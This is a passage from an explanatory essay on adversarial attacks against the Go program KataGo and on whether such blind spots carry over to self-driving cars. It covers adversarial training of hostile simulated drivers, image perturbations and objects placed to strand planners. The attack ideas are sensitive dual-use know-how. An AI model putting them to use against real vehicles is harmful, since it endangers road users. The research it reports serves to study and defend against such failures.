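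Combining convolutional and transformer layers helps to some extent. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* introduces ResTNet, which alternates the two. It raised the win rate in 19×19 Go from 53.6 to 60.9 percent and handled circular groups better. Tseng and colleagues describe this design as more robust on a set of ring positions from the original attack, but still vulnerable.

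### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Stopping a fixed attack, one that does not change in response to the defence, took little compute every time. In the first of the nine rounds, KataGo's results against the original adversary stopped improving after 14 GPU-days. Across all nine rounds, the defence used 282 GPU-days and the attack used 5,114, about 18 times as much.

Each repair covered little more than the attack that prompted it, although those figures seem to favour the defender. A trained adversary plays much the same way in every game, so KataGo only has to learn a narrow family of positions. In an adaptive attack, the attacker trains against the repaired program and searches for whatever the repair missed. Wu's comment on *Beyond the Board* lists some of the ways ring fights differ: the size of the ring, whether it has an eye (an enclosed empty space that helps a group survive), whether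 the group inside is alive, how many liberties every group has, and whether there is another ring within the ring. These features combine in many ways, and learning some combinations helps the network surprisingly little with the others, so the attacker needs to find only one that the network gets wrong.

A person does not have to learn the combinations separately, because the same defence works against all the ring attacks that Tseng and colleagues analysed. The defender captures the weak group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring.

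The defences did make attacks need more computation. The table gives the total computation used to produce each ring adversary, including any earlier adversary it was developed from.

| Victim | Adversary's training (GPU-days) | Share of victim's training | Wins at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 2,223 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,476 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3,671 | 9% | 75% |
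| After nine rounds, ninth adversary | 7,337 | 26% | 59% |
| After nine rounds, new adversary | 1,401 | 5% | 4% |

Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute than Wang and colleagues did, so the original attack appears here as 10 percent of KataGo's total instead of 14. Against the officially retrained networks, attackers used roughly 1.7 to 2 times as much compute as the original attack and won less often. KataGo's training compute had nearly doubled in the meantime, though, so the attackers' share hardly changed. By this measure, the nine-round defence did better against its own adversary and worse against the new one at low search.

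Since each repair takes little compute, Tseng and colleagues think a program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks. The main obstacle is finding those attacks, so they recommend faster ways of generating them. They also suggest letting the victim keep learning during an attack, because victim-play relies on a victim that doesn't change.

### Why self-play is the suspect

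With convolutions ruled out as the root cause, Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely remaining candidate. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits is unlikely to explore lines that neither side would choose. If both copies wrongly judge a ring to be safe, neither tries to capture it, its owner often wins, and the results reinforce the mistake. Self-play's theoretical guarantee holds only if training eventually penalizes such errors.

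*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) found this kind of error in games where the researchers could check positions against perfect play. In some positions, the player to move should have lost but won because the opponent, a copy of the same program, missed its chance. The value network therefore learned to misjudge these positions. The study used three training runs and a sample of positions, and it did not cover full-size Go, so it shows that the mechanism exists but not that it caused the ring weakness.

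Wu puts more weight on the scarcity of ring positions. In the discussion under *Go has been un-solved*, Wu estimated that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of games. A method of counting liberties that fails only on them is right more than 99.9 percent of the time, so training exerts almost no pressure to replace it with a more complicated one. The quick improvement after Wu added ring positions supports this account. The two explanations are compatible, since self-play determines which positions are scarce.

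Varying the starting positions in training has not been enough on its own to repair the Go programs. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes how KataGo starts some self-play games after a few semi-random moves, or from slightly altered positions from its earlier games. Both methods mostly produce positions close to those the program reaches anyway.

The evidence that self-play causes the vulnerability still comes largely from ruling out other causes. Tseng and colleagues changed the network but kept the training method, so they could not tell whether the cause was self-play or a more general tendency of neural networks to learn shortcuts. A fairer test would attack a strong Go program trained against a varied population of opponents, or with a method such as DeepNash, which approximates unexploitable play in the board game Stratego. Tseng and colleagues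 propose both methods as possible ways to make a program robust.

### KataGo in 2026

The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024. The first of a larger and stronger series of KataGo networks appeared that same month, but Tseng and colleagues did not test it because they would have had to rework their attack software to run it.

KataGo has changed considerably since then. According to its public training log, the version released on 29 July 2026 was the first official one to support transformers, which the developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier models. Self-play began moving to transformers in late August, and the highest-rated network is now a transformer. In September the developers wrote that training problems were probably still holding the transformers back.

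Nobody appears to have published a test of the ring attack, fixed or adaptive, on these networks. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of becoming less so as it grew stronger, which gives little reason to expect that the new design solves the problem by itself. But that transformer never trained on Wu's ring positions and was much weaker than today's KataGo, so it is a poor guide to how often an attacker would now win.

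In an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". Wu expects that some combination of a large enough ring and the right surroundings will still make the network fail, however many examples the training includes.

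## Theory: which parts of the Go result should apply to cars

The inference from Go programs to cars, or carry-over argument, works only if five conditions hold:

1. A system with good average-case performance still has blind spots.
2. An attacker can find them at an affordable cost.
3. The attacker can create the situations that trigger them, by means available on a road.
4. The error becomes a dangerous action before anything corrects it.
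5. Someone has a reason to do it.

All five conditions held in Go. KataGo played better than any human but still misjudged rings of stones. Training the adversary took a fraction of the computation used to train KataGo, and the adversary needed only legal moves to exploit this weakness. The rules did not let KataGo take back a losing move, and the aim of the game is to win. For cars, whether the conditions hold depends partly on how the attacker reaches the driving system.

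### Two routes from the board to the road

One way to make a self-driving car fail is for a driver, cyclist or pedestrian to do something that the car handles badly, even though its sensors report everything correctly. This is the closer parallel to Go, where KataGo always had the correct position of every stone.

The other route is to attack perception by changing something the sensors pick up, which gives the car a false picture of the road. Go has no real equivalent. In an end-to-end model, the two routes are harder to tell apart because one network both interprets the image and chooses the path.

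Lan and colleagues tried something like the perception route on KataGo in 2022. According to Wang and colleagues, they added two extra moves to the position that the network received, and KataGo then played poorly when it searched fewer than 50 visits. Wang and colleagues considered this unrealistic because the altered input implied that KataGo had itself just chosen a bad move, and an attacker who could force its moves could simply make it resign. This objection does not apply to a sticker on a road sign, but it does apply to any attack that requires editing images inside a car's computer, since someone with that much control may have easier ways to cause a crash.

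### Strong on average, weak in places

In rock-paper-scissors, a player can score well on average and still be easy to beat. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a player who always chooses rock averages +0.4 a round in a tournament where 60 percent of the others choose scissors, 20 percent rock and 20 percent paper. But anyone who notices the habit can play paper and win every time.

Exploitability measures that weakness. If $U(\pi,\sigma)$ is the average score of policy $\pi$ against opponent $\sigma$, then the exploitability of $\pi$ is

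$$E(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\min_{\sigma}U(\pi',\sigma)-\min_{\sigma}U(\pi,\sigma)$$

The first term is the score that the best possible player can guarantee against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors it is 0, which a player achieves by choosing each option a third of the time. The second term is the score of $\pi$ against the opponent that best exploits it. For the player who always chooses rock, it is −1, so the exploitability is 1. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, has an exploitability of 0.25.

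Nobody can calculate how well the best possible opponent would do against a Go program, because the game has around $10^{172}$ possible positions. A trained adversary's results give a lower bound. Wang and colleagues point out that a Go program must have some weaknesses, because perfect play is out of reach. Self-driving cars surely have weaknesses too, so the open question is how bad those weaknesses are.

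Rock-paper-scissors is also non-transitive: rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock loses to paper. Theorists had argued that games such as Go become more transitive as the players get stronger. If so, a program that beat every strong player should be unlikely to lose to a weak one. Wang and colleagues still found a loop in which their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

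Self-play can cycle in the same way without improving. Suppose a learner always trains against its latest copy. If the copy plays rock, the learner switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the previous one, but each has an exploitability of 1. Averaged over time, the learner plays each move a third of the time, and nobody can exploit that mixture. The mathematical guarantees for idealised self-play rely on this sort of averaging, whereas a deployed program normally uses its current network.

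Driving adds another problem, because road users share an interest in not crashing. In zero-sum self-play, where one side's gain is the other's loss, each copy of the agent benefits from finding the other's mistakes. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, argue that in cooperative self-play the copies instead avoid each other's weaknesses, because exposing them would hurt both. This leaves agents that work well with their own copies but badly with agents they haven't trained with.

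Research on self-play driving partly fits this account. *CounterPlay* (2026) describes how robust driving emerged in the Gigaflow project from 1.6 billion simulated kilometres of self-play, and *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) cites agents that reached their goals over 99 percent of the time with few collisions. But *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) found that similar policies, trained on a real city's map, exploited flaws in the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such policies can diverge from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people.

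Faults like these show up in ordinary simulated traffic, so developers can find them more easily than KataGo's ring weakness. Self-play is only one way of training a driving system, and in *DriveZero* (2026) it gave no consistent advantage over training a single car among other traffic. If self-play caused the ring weakness, a car trained mainly on human driving may not share that cause, but it will have had less practice against anyone trying to make it fail.

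Test mileage is weak evidence about whether an attacker could make a car crash. Suppose a situation that always makes the car crash arises by chance once in 100 million kilometres on average. A fleet that covers 50 million kilometres has a 61 percent chance of never meeting it, but an attacker who can stage the situation can cause a crash on every attempt.

The general pattern in the Go results is more likely to apply to cars than the specific exploits are. The passing exploit depended on a scoring rule, and the ring exploit on how a network judges the safety of a group of stones, neither of which has an obvious counterpart in driving. That is a good reason to be cautious about extending the results to other systems, and not to expect a car to have its own version of the ring. The general pattern is that a network learned something that was right almost all the time, and because it was fixed,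 it could lose the same way repeatedly, where a person would work out what had gone wrong after a defeat or two. Image networks show the same pattern, and researchers knew of it long before the Go attacks.

### When the attacker also wants to avoid a crash

The exploitability formula is not useful if the opponent can ram the car. The best and worst drivers both crash against their worst opponent, so the formula's two terms are equal and both drivers have an exploitability of zero. An adversary trained only to make a car crash is therefore likely to learn to ram it, which doesn't show how well the car drives.

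Lauffer and colleagues call the general problem self-sabotage. A small game like theirs shows how they solve it. The victim chooses a row, the adversary chooses a column, and both receive the number shown:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary that wants only to hurt the victim always plays E. The victim learns nothing from this, because neither of its choices helps. Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be the best reply to at least one policy that a partner might follow:

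$$\min_{\sigma}U(\pi,\sigma)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sigma\in BR(\pi')\ \text{for some}\ \pi'$$

Here $BR(\pi')$ is the set of policies that earn the adversary the most against $\pi'$. The requirement rules out E, which is not a best reply to any victim policy. It allows D, which is the best reply to B, so a victim that always plays A can get 0. The victim's best defence is to play A and B equally often, which earns it 0.5 against either C or D. In a zero-sum game such as Go, the requirement changes nothing, since beating the victim already serves the adversary's interest.

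They tested this on Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. An agent trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a rational adversary. The agent had learned to expect the cooks to pass each other clockwise. The adversary went counterclockwise, which would have worked with another partner, and the two blocked each other. Two cars that meet in a narrow street can get stuck in a similar way if each waits for the other to pull in.

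However, a test that requires only that the adversary be rational can miss weaknesses. In another test, two players who could not see each other earned points by collecting coins of the same colour. An unrestricted adversary reduced every victim to zero by collecting nothing. Against the rational adversary, the self-play agent still scored 0.96, close to its 0.98 in training. Lauffer and colleagues then searched for partners with whom a second trained agent did well and the victim did badly, and the victim's score dropped to 0.16.

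This second search measures regret, the gap between what the victim achieved and what another agent could have achieved in the same situation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* used regret to look for weaknesses in a pretrained agent that plays simulated football, where players both cooperate and compete. For driving, this suggests a sensible definition of a blind spot as an encounter that the car handles badly but a competent driver would have come through safely. This definition excludes ramming, because no driver could have avoided it.

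Both definitions leave room for judgment. The rationality rule allows very odd behaviour as long as it would suit some imaginable partner. It also depends on what the attacker is assumed to want, since a driver who brakes sharply to get hit and claim on the insurance is acting rationally. Regret depends on which competent driver is chosen for comparison.

### Why networks misread images

The number of possible Go positions is tiny compared with the number of possible camera images. A colour image with one million pixels contains three million values, so the number of possible images of that size has more than seven million digits, and a car usually has several cameras.

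Having many inputs helps an attacker because small changes to each one add up. Suppose a network's score for "stop sign" were a weighted sum of its inputs, $\sum_i w_i x_i$. An attacker who shifts every input by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, which grows with the number of inputs. Real networks are more complicated, but they often behave like a weighted sum when their inputs change only slightly.

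*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a different explanation. It shows that ordinary image collections contain "non-robust features". These patterns predict the right label well, but people cannot make sense of them and small changes destroy them. Training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use them. This resembles the ring weakness, where a shortcut also worked in nearly all the training data.

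Some theorists have argued that no training method could solve the problem. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi and colleagues treat an image as a point in an $n$-dimensional cube, with one dimension for each value. Take any class of images to which the network assigns less than half of the cube. An image from that class is either misclassified already or lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of an image with a different label, with probability at least

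$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

where $U$ is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. The proof relies on a peculiarity of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure: almost every point in a large region lies close to its boundary. For an image with three million values, changing each by 0.1 percent of its range gives $\varepsilon\approx1.7$. If $U$ were 1, the bound would then exceed 99.999 percent.

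But the guarantee depends on $U$, which is 1 only if the images of a class are spread evenly over the whole cube, and real photographs are not. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that whether a robust classifier exists depends on how tightly the data are packed into small volumes, and they note that people are quite robust at vision. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) gives a simple example with two small, well-separated classes, where the guaranteed probability is zero or below and therefore guarantees nothing.

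Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked which case real images resemble. They measured the volume occupied by classes of seed photographs, food photographs and AI-generated pictures, and found that it shrank at least exponentially as resolution rose. This made the inevitability bound meaningless again, but attacks still got easier at higher resolution in their tests of 192 networks. For one network that they had trained to resist attacks, 90 percent of attacks on seed images succeeded with a typical change of 2.6 percent of the pixel range at 64×64 pixels, and 0.5 percent at 400×400. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that geometry alone probably does not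 explain practical attacks.

Networks may be vulnerable because they define their categories too loosely. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied small images made of 3,072 values, so the space of possible images has 3,072 dimensions. The set of inputs that an ordinary network confidently called "cat" had about 3,060 dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for natural images of a class. If the set of inputs a network calls "cat" fills almost the whole space, every other picture is close to one of them. Among 18 networks, the more robust ones had tighter categories, but even the best had about 250 dimensions. This evidence is mostly correlational, so tighter categories may be a result of robustness and not its cause.

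Most of this theory concerns faint changes spread over a whole image, not the patches an attacker can put beside a road. It therefore gives good reason to think that a car's vision has blind spots, but much less reason to think an attacker can exploit them.

### The disputed price of robustness

A manufacturer might accept slightly worse everyday vision in its cars in return for better protection against attackers. If that tradeoff is unavoidable, protecting cars against a rare attacker would cause more ordinary mistakes every day.

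*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) argued that for some kinds of data, a trade-off between the two is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues imagined a task with one reliable clue, which is right, say, 95 percent of the time, and many weak clues, each slightly correlated with the right answer. Together, the weak clues give almost perfect accuracy. But an attacker can reverse them all by shifting each one a little, so a robust classifier has to ignore them and can be only 95 percent accurate.

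Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images are different. In four standard image collections, the distance between the closest images from different classes was 3 to 7 times the size of a typical attack, apart from a handful of mislabelled or noisy examples. A classifier that picks the nearest class cannot be fooled by a change smaller than half that distance, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist for such data. They blame existing training methods for the loss of accuracy, but their proof does not provide a better method.

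The loss of accuracy is large in practice. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or similar design. On unaltered images, the robust classifiers were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the test. The average loss was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Researchers are still trying to remove this loss, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) aims to improve accuracy and robustness together.

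Driving may be less favourable to robustness than the image collections that Yang and colleagues measured. A pedestrian about to step off the kerb can look just like one who is waiting, so scenes that call for braking may differ very little from scenes that call for carrying on. Robustness could then require some loss of accuracy, even if a classifier of cat and truck photographs can have both.

### Finding a weakness and staging it

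The attack on KataGo relied on playing a copy of the program over and over. An attacker on the road has far fewer chances to practice, unless they can get a copy of the driving software or build a good enough substitute. Each attempt against a real car takes minutes, may be dangerous and is visible to other people. The manufacturer can search its own system for weaknesses far more easily than any outsider can.

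Attackers benefit because a fleet usually shares one model, which stays the same between updates. A trick that works on one car is likely to work on every other car with the same software and sensors, whereas human drivers don't all share the same mistakes. One successful search could therefore enable attacks on thousands of vehicles. The manufacturer can also repair the whole fleet with one update, although the Go repairs did not hold for long once attackers trained against the new version.

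Exploiting a weakness through another driver's behaviour is harder than exploiting one in Go. The ring trap closed slowly, and KataGo had to keep playing. A car may share the road with a hostile driver for only a few seconds, and it can turn off. The hostile driver is also limited by physics and risks injury. A slow trap is therefore much less plausible than a single badly timed manoeuvre. In an attack on the car's perception, by contrast, a printed pattern can stay in place for days as cars pass.

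### From a wrong answer to a crash

KataGo could not recover once it had lost a ring. A car processes new images many times a second, so it can correct many errors before they cause harm. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car needs about 14 metres to stop when braking hard at 7 metres per second squared. To prevent it from stopping in time, an attack that hides the pedestrian must work for the first 26 metres, or about 1.9 seconds. At 20 images a second, that is 38 images in a row. If the attack fooled the detector on 90 percent of images, independently each time, the chance of fooling it on all 38 would be less than 2 percent. But the errors are not independent, since the same pattern stays in view from a similar angle, so the true figure could be much higher.

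A car in trouble can also slow down, an option Go players lack because each move is final and passing is rarely safe. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compared two versions of one planner, each starting close to the edge of the road. The version trained by self-play slowed and steered back into its lane, while the version trained to imitate human drivers drifted off the road. The self-play version had often been in such positions during training, but they are rare in recordings of human driving. This counts against reading the Go result to mean that self-play is only a source of weakness.

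But slowing down works only if some part of the system detects that something is wrong. KataGo's confidence was not a useful warning, and a car equally confident that the road is clear would not brake. The correction then has to come from a source that does not share the error, such as a different kind of sensor, a separate check on the planned path or an attentive driver. Stopping can also be dangerous, and an attacker may be trying to cause a needless emergency stop.

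### Reasons to attack a car

A Go adversary needs no motive beyond winning. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2023) points to critical infrastructure and automated trading as settings where bad actors have an incentive to exploit weaknesses like those found in Go AIs. It is less obvious how an attacker would profit from fooling a car, and there are simpler ways to cause harm, such as removing a stop sign, which affects human drivers too.

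An adversarial input makes more sense for an attacker who wants only automated cars to fail, who wants to affect many of them, or who wants the result to look like a software fault. A rival company, an extortionist or someone who objects to robotaxis on their street might have such aims. Other people may exploit a car's predictable behavior without wishing anyone harm. A driver who learns that robotaxis always brake for a car cutting in can save a few seconds each time by doing so, and may not think about whether the driver behind the robotaxi can stop in time.

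## Simulated traffic: other road users as the attack

Researchers can repeat the Go experiment almost step by step in a traffic simulator. They freeze a driving policy, the program that chooses a car's actions, and add another car whose software learns to make that policy fail. The added car can only steer, accelerate and brake, much as the Go adversary could only place stones and pass. Other studies search, without a learning opponent, for ordinary objects or manoeuvres that a driving system handles badly.

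### Training a hostile driver

The hostile car learns by trial and error. At each step, its network takes in the scene and chooses an action, the simulator moves every car, and the victim responds as it would to any other traffic. The hostile car then receives a reward, a number tied to the outcome the researchers are looking for, such as a crash. Over many episodes, training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Standard reinforcement learning is enough because the victim's driving policy stays fixed, so the victim is effectively part of the simulated world.

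*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021) applies this method at a T-junction in the CARLA simulator. Two victims had to drive straight across while the adversary turned left. Each car's network received an 84 by 84 pixel front-camera image and chose one of nine control commands. The victims trained for 610 episodes with no adversary present. Sharif and Marijan then froze them and trained an adversary with gray-box access against one of them for 101 episodes, using about a fifth as many steps as the victims' training.

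One adversary was trained with a reward for collisions and for driving off the road, the other with a reward only for driving off the road. Each cell below gives the figures for the two victims. The error rates range from 0 to 1 and are averages over 50 test episodes.

| | No adversary | Collision reward | Off-road reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with cars | 0 / 0 | 0.19 / 0.10 | 0.55 / 0.40 |
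| Collisions with other objects | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0 / 0.15 | 0.65 / 0.28 |
| Steering out of the lane | 0.09 / 0.28 | 0.16 / 0.38 | 0.91 / 0.97 |
| Seconds to first collision | none | 59.7 / 28.0 | 13.8 / 14.5 |

The adversary that was not rewarded for collisions caused more of them than the one that was. It repeatedly steered off the road at the junction, and the victims, which had never encountered a car that did this, left their lanes and hit objects and each other. Part of the difference is an artefact, because episodes with the collision-seeking adversary ended early after a crash and so recorded fewer later errors. Still, the result resembles the humanoid experiments, in which a blocker made runners fall over by lying on the ground in odd postures.

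Unlike KataGo, the victims were weak to begin with. One had a lane error rate of 0.28 with no adversary on the road, and the test episodes lasted 2,000 steps, about four times as long as the average training episode. The experiment shows that the training method works on cars, but it gives little evidence about whether a good driving policy has a comparable weakness.

### Crashes that are the victim's fault

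Researchers use three kinds of limit to stop an adversary from ramming its victim. Caps on acceleration and how quickly it changes keep the adversary to movements a real car can make. Lane and traffic rules exclude behaviour such as driving the wrong way. A fault-based reward counts only crashes that the victim should have avoided.

*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan, Paras and Bera, 2025) includes a weak version of the third limit. On a simulated motorway, the adversary gets 1 point if only the victim crashes and 0.5 if both cars do, and loses a point if it crashes alone. It can therefore still earn points by ramming the victim, but only half as many as when the victim crashes alone. The victim's average reward fell when it drove among these adversaries, but the paper does not report how many crashes there were or who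 caused them.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, made the reward depend on who was at fault. Their victim, trained by reinforcement learning, drove on a three-lane motorway and received the positions and speeds of the six nearest cars. A rule-based safety check could replace its dangerous actions. To assign blame, they adapted responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules from the car-technology company Mobileye that includes not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly.

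The attacker earned 1 point if the victim caused a crash without trying to avoid it, and 0.5 if the victim did try, by braking hard or abandoning a lane change. The attacker lost up to a point when the other car was at fault, and 0.05 for every step that passed, which encouraged it to act quickly. It could also earn points by leading the victim into a third car.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues ran a million test episodes with and without the attacker. With ten cars on the road, the victim was mainly to blame for 51 crashes without the attacker and 1,172 with it. In 821 of the 1,172, the victim did nothing to avoid the crash, a failure that never occurred without the attacker. Crashes that were mainly the victim's fault also rose on busier roads, from 69 to 755 with 15 cars and from 45 to 677 with 20.

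That is a 23-fold increase on the emptiest road, but still only one crash in about 850 episodes, whereas the ring adversary beat KataGo in more than nine games out of ten. The victim may have been fairly sound, helped by its safety check, or the attacker may have been weak, since it trained for only 100,000 episodes, each of which ended once the victim had driven out of its neighbourhood. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

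The count also depends on the rules for blame. In 504 of the 1,172 crashes, the victim moved into the middle lane from the left just as the attacker moved into it from the right. Zhang, Peng and colleagues describe the responsibility as shared, but they put most of it on the car coming from the left because Chinese traffic law requires that car to give way. Under a different rule, much of the damage would count as the attacker's fault. Another 657 crashes were the fault of the other car, almost always the attacker, although the reward discouraged such crashes.

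The crashes revealed a flaw in the victim's training, which had penalised every crash equally, whoever caused it. In one episode, the victim was caught between a car ahead and a car coming up behind, and it drove into the one ahead. Braking would have left the driver behind at fault. A human driver would probably see a large difference between those outcomes.

### Hostile traffic around end-to-end models

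The victims on the simulated motorways received exact positions, which no car on a real road gets. In *Driving in Corner Case*, Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) instead tested UniAD and VAD, two standard end-to-end research models that plan from camera images and were trained on recordings of real driving. The test scenes came from 500 segments of real traffic recorded by Waymo, and an image generator turned each simulated moment into realistic camera pictures for the model.

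Each test consists of two runs. In the first, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements while the model drives, and the platform records the model's path. A prediction network trained on real traffic then proposes 32 possible paths for a nearby vehicle. The platform chooses the path $\tau$ with the highest score:

$$\text{Score}(\tau)=p\cdot c^{\,w_c}\cdot e^{-w_j J},\qquad c=\gamma^{\,t-1}$$

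$p$ is the probability that the prediction network gives the path, $t$ is the time step at which it would hit the model's recorded path, $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1, and $J$ measures how abruptly the acceleration changes. The weights $w_c$ and $w_j$ balance the terms. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, $w_c$ is 1 and both paths are equally smooth, a path with a probability of 20 percent that leads to a collision at step 11 scores about 0.07, and beats a path with a probability of 5 percent that leads to an immediate collision. The score therefore favours both early collisions and ordinary-looking driving. In the second run, the vehicle follows the chosen path while the model drives the same scene again.

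Hostile traffic cut the share of segments UniAD completed from 86.7 to 39.8 percent, and the share VAD completed from 80.6 to 40.8 percent. UniAD's score for avoiding collisions fell from 0.89 to 0.55 and VAD's from 0.85 to 0.57, while their scores for staying on the road surface hardly changed. In one example from Geng and colleagues, UniAD began to swerve but still crashed, and VAD took no evasive action.

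These drops are much larger than those in the motorway study, but the test is harsher in ways that have little to do with blind spots. The platform does not score fault, so some crashes may have been unavoidable for any driver. Geng and colleagues did not run a human driver or a stronger planner through the same scenes, which would have helped identify them. The score also has no minimum probability, so the platform can pick a very unlikely path if the more likely ones don't come near the victim.

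The test conditions also made driving harder for the models. UniAD detected objects about half as accurately in the generated images as in real ones (18.5 against 37.9 on a standard measure). Both conditions used generated images, so image quality alone cannot explain the drop between them, but late detection does more harm when another car cuts in. The models also updated their plans only twice a second, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres between updates.

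### Planners that stop for harmless objects

An attacker may not need to drive. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) looked for objects that are plainly out of a car's way, such as boxes beside the road or a parked bicycle, but still make its planner stop the car or abandon a manoeuvre. It tested two versions of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and one of Autoware, another open-source system. Their planners follow rules written by engineers and contain no neural network. They received the exact position of every object, so errors in perception played no part.

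Their tool, PlanFuzz, starts from a recorded situation in which the car should keep going. It adds objects at random, moves any that intrude on the car's lane or break a traffic rule to the nearest permitted place, and runs the planner. If the planner stops the car, the tool has found a flaw. If not, it measures how close the planner came to stopping the car, for example by how much free width was left, then makes small changes to the closest cases and tries again. When it started from suitable situations, it found each flaw in an average of 46 seconds, while a general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours.

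PlanFuzz found nine flaws. Seven could strand the car permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop. One of the simplest was in Apollo, which added a safety margin of 0.4 metres to every obstacle. In a lane 2.7 metres wide with an object just outside each edge, this left 1.9 metres of usable width, less than the 2.11 metres the software allowed for the car, so the planner treated the empty lane as blocked. Autoware had a similar flaw with a larger margin. In simulation, its car stopped about 10 metres short of two cardboard boxes, both outside the lane, and was still there half an hour later.

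Another flaw affected junctions with stop signs. Apollo kept a list of road users that had arrived earlier and waited for each to leave. The list included a bicycle parked off the road, so the car waited indefinitely.

These results show that a driving system can have blind spots even without any learned component. They are closer to KataGo's passing exploit than to the ring, because each comes from a particular rule that an engineer can find and change. But fixing a flaw by shrinking a safety margin also means driving closer to real obstacles. All the flaws in Apollo 5.0 were still present in version 6.0, the latest at the time.

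Wan and colleagues needed the source code to find the flaws, but an attacker needs only the objects to exploit them. The attacks usually strand the car and block the road, which would be a serious problem for a robotaxi company but less of a threat to the passenger's safety. The main physical danger is that a driver behind the car fails to stop in time.

### Policies trained by self-play

KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its closest counterpart in driving is a policy that learned among copies of itself. The best-known example is in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). In its simulator, Gigaflow, one network with six million weights controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, with up to 150 road users in each simulated area. The network trained without any recordings of human drivers and covered 1.6 billion kilometres,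 equivalent to 9,500 years of driving, in less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

The network receives positions, sizes and speeds, not images, and the simulator hides some objects and adds random errors. Each road user gets rewards for reaching its goal and penalties for collisions, running red lights and other faults, but the sizes of these vary randomly between road users. Some therefore drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a very small number drive against the traffic. A car's network receives the sizes of its own rewards and penalties but not those of others, so it has to handle drivers with unknown habits.

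This gives Gigaflow's policy a more varied set of agents to train with than KataGo had. The range is still limited, because no road user is rewarded for making another one crash. *SHRED* (2026), a later self-play project, also points out that every road user in Gigaflow moves according to the same simplified model of a steered vehicle. A simulated pedestrian therefore moves like a very small car and can't step sideways off a kerb.

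Without further training, the policy beat the best previous results on three independent driving benchmarks. In one of them, built from recorded traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each collision and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because a simulated car swerved into the policy's car or the scene began with two road users already overlapping.

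Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that their simulated drivers averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, compared with one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States. But they measured this in unusually calm traffic. They reduced the random disturbances, let the policy adjust its controls more often and set every road user to put safety first. Human drivers share the road with people who are drunk, distracted or in a hurry. The figure describes average-case performance among careful copies of the same driver, which is close to the opposite of an adversarial test.

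Sisask and colleagues, who hope to put a self-play policy on the streets of Tartu, Estonia, tried the same approach on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes. Their networks had about a tenth as many weights as Gigaflow's, and the better of the two scored 30 out of 100 on one set of CARLA routes, compared with Gigaflow's 93. They then watched recordings to find out why.

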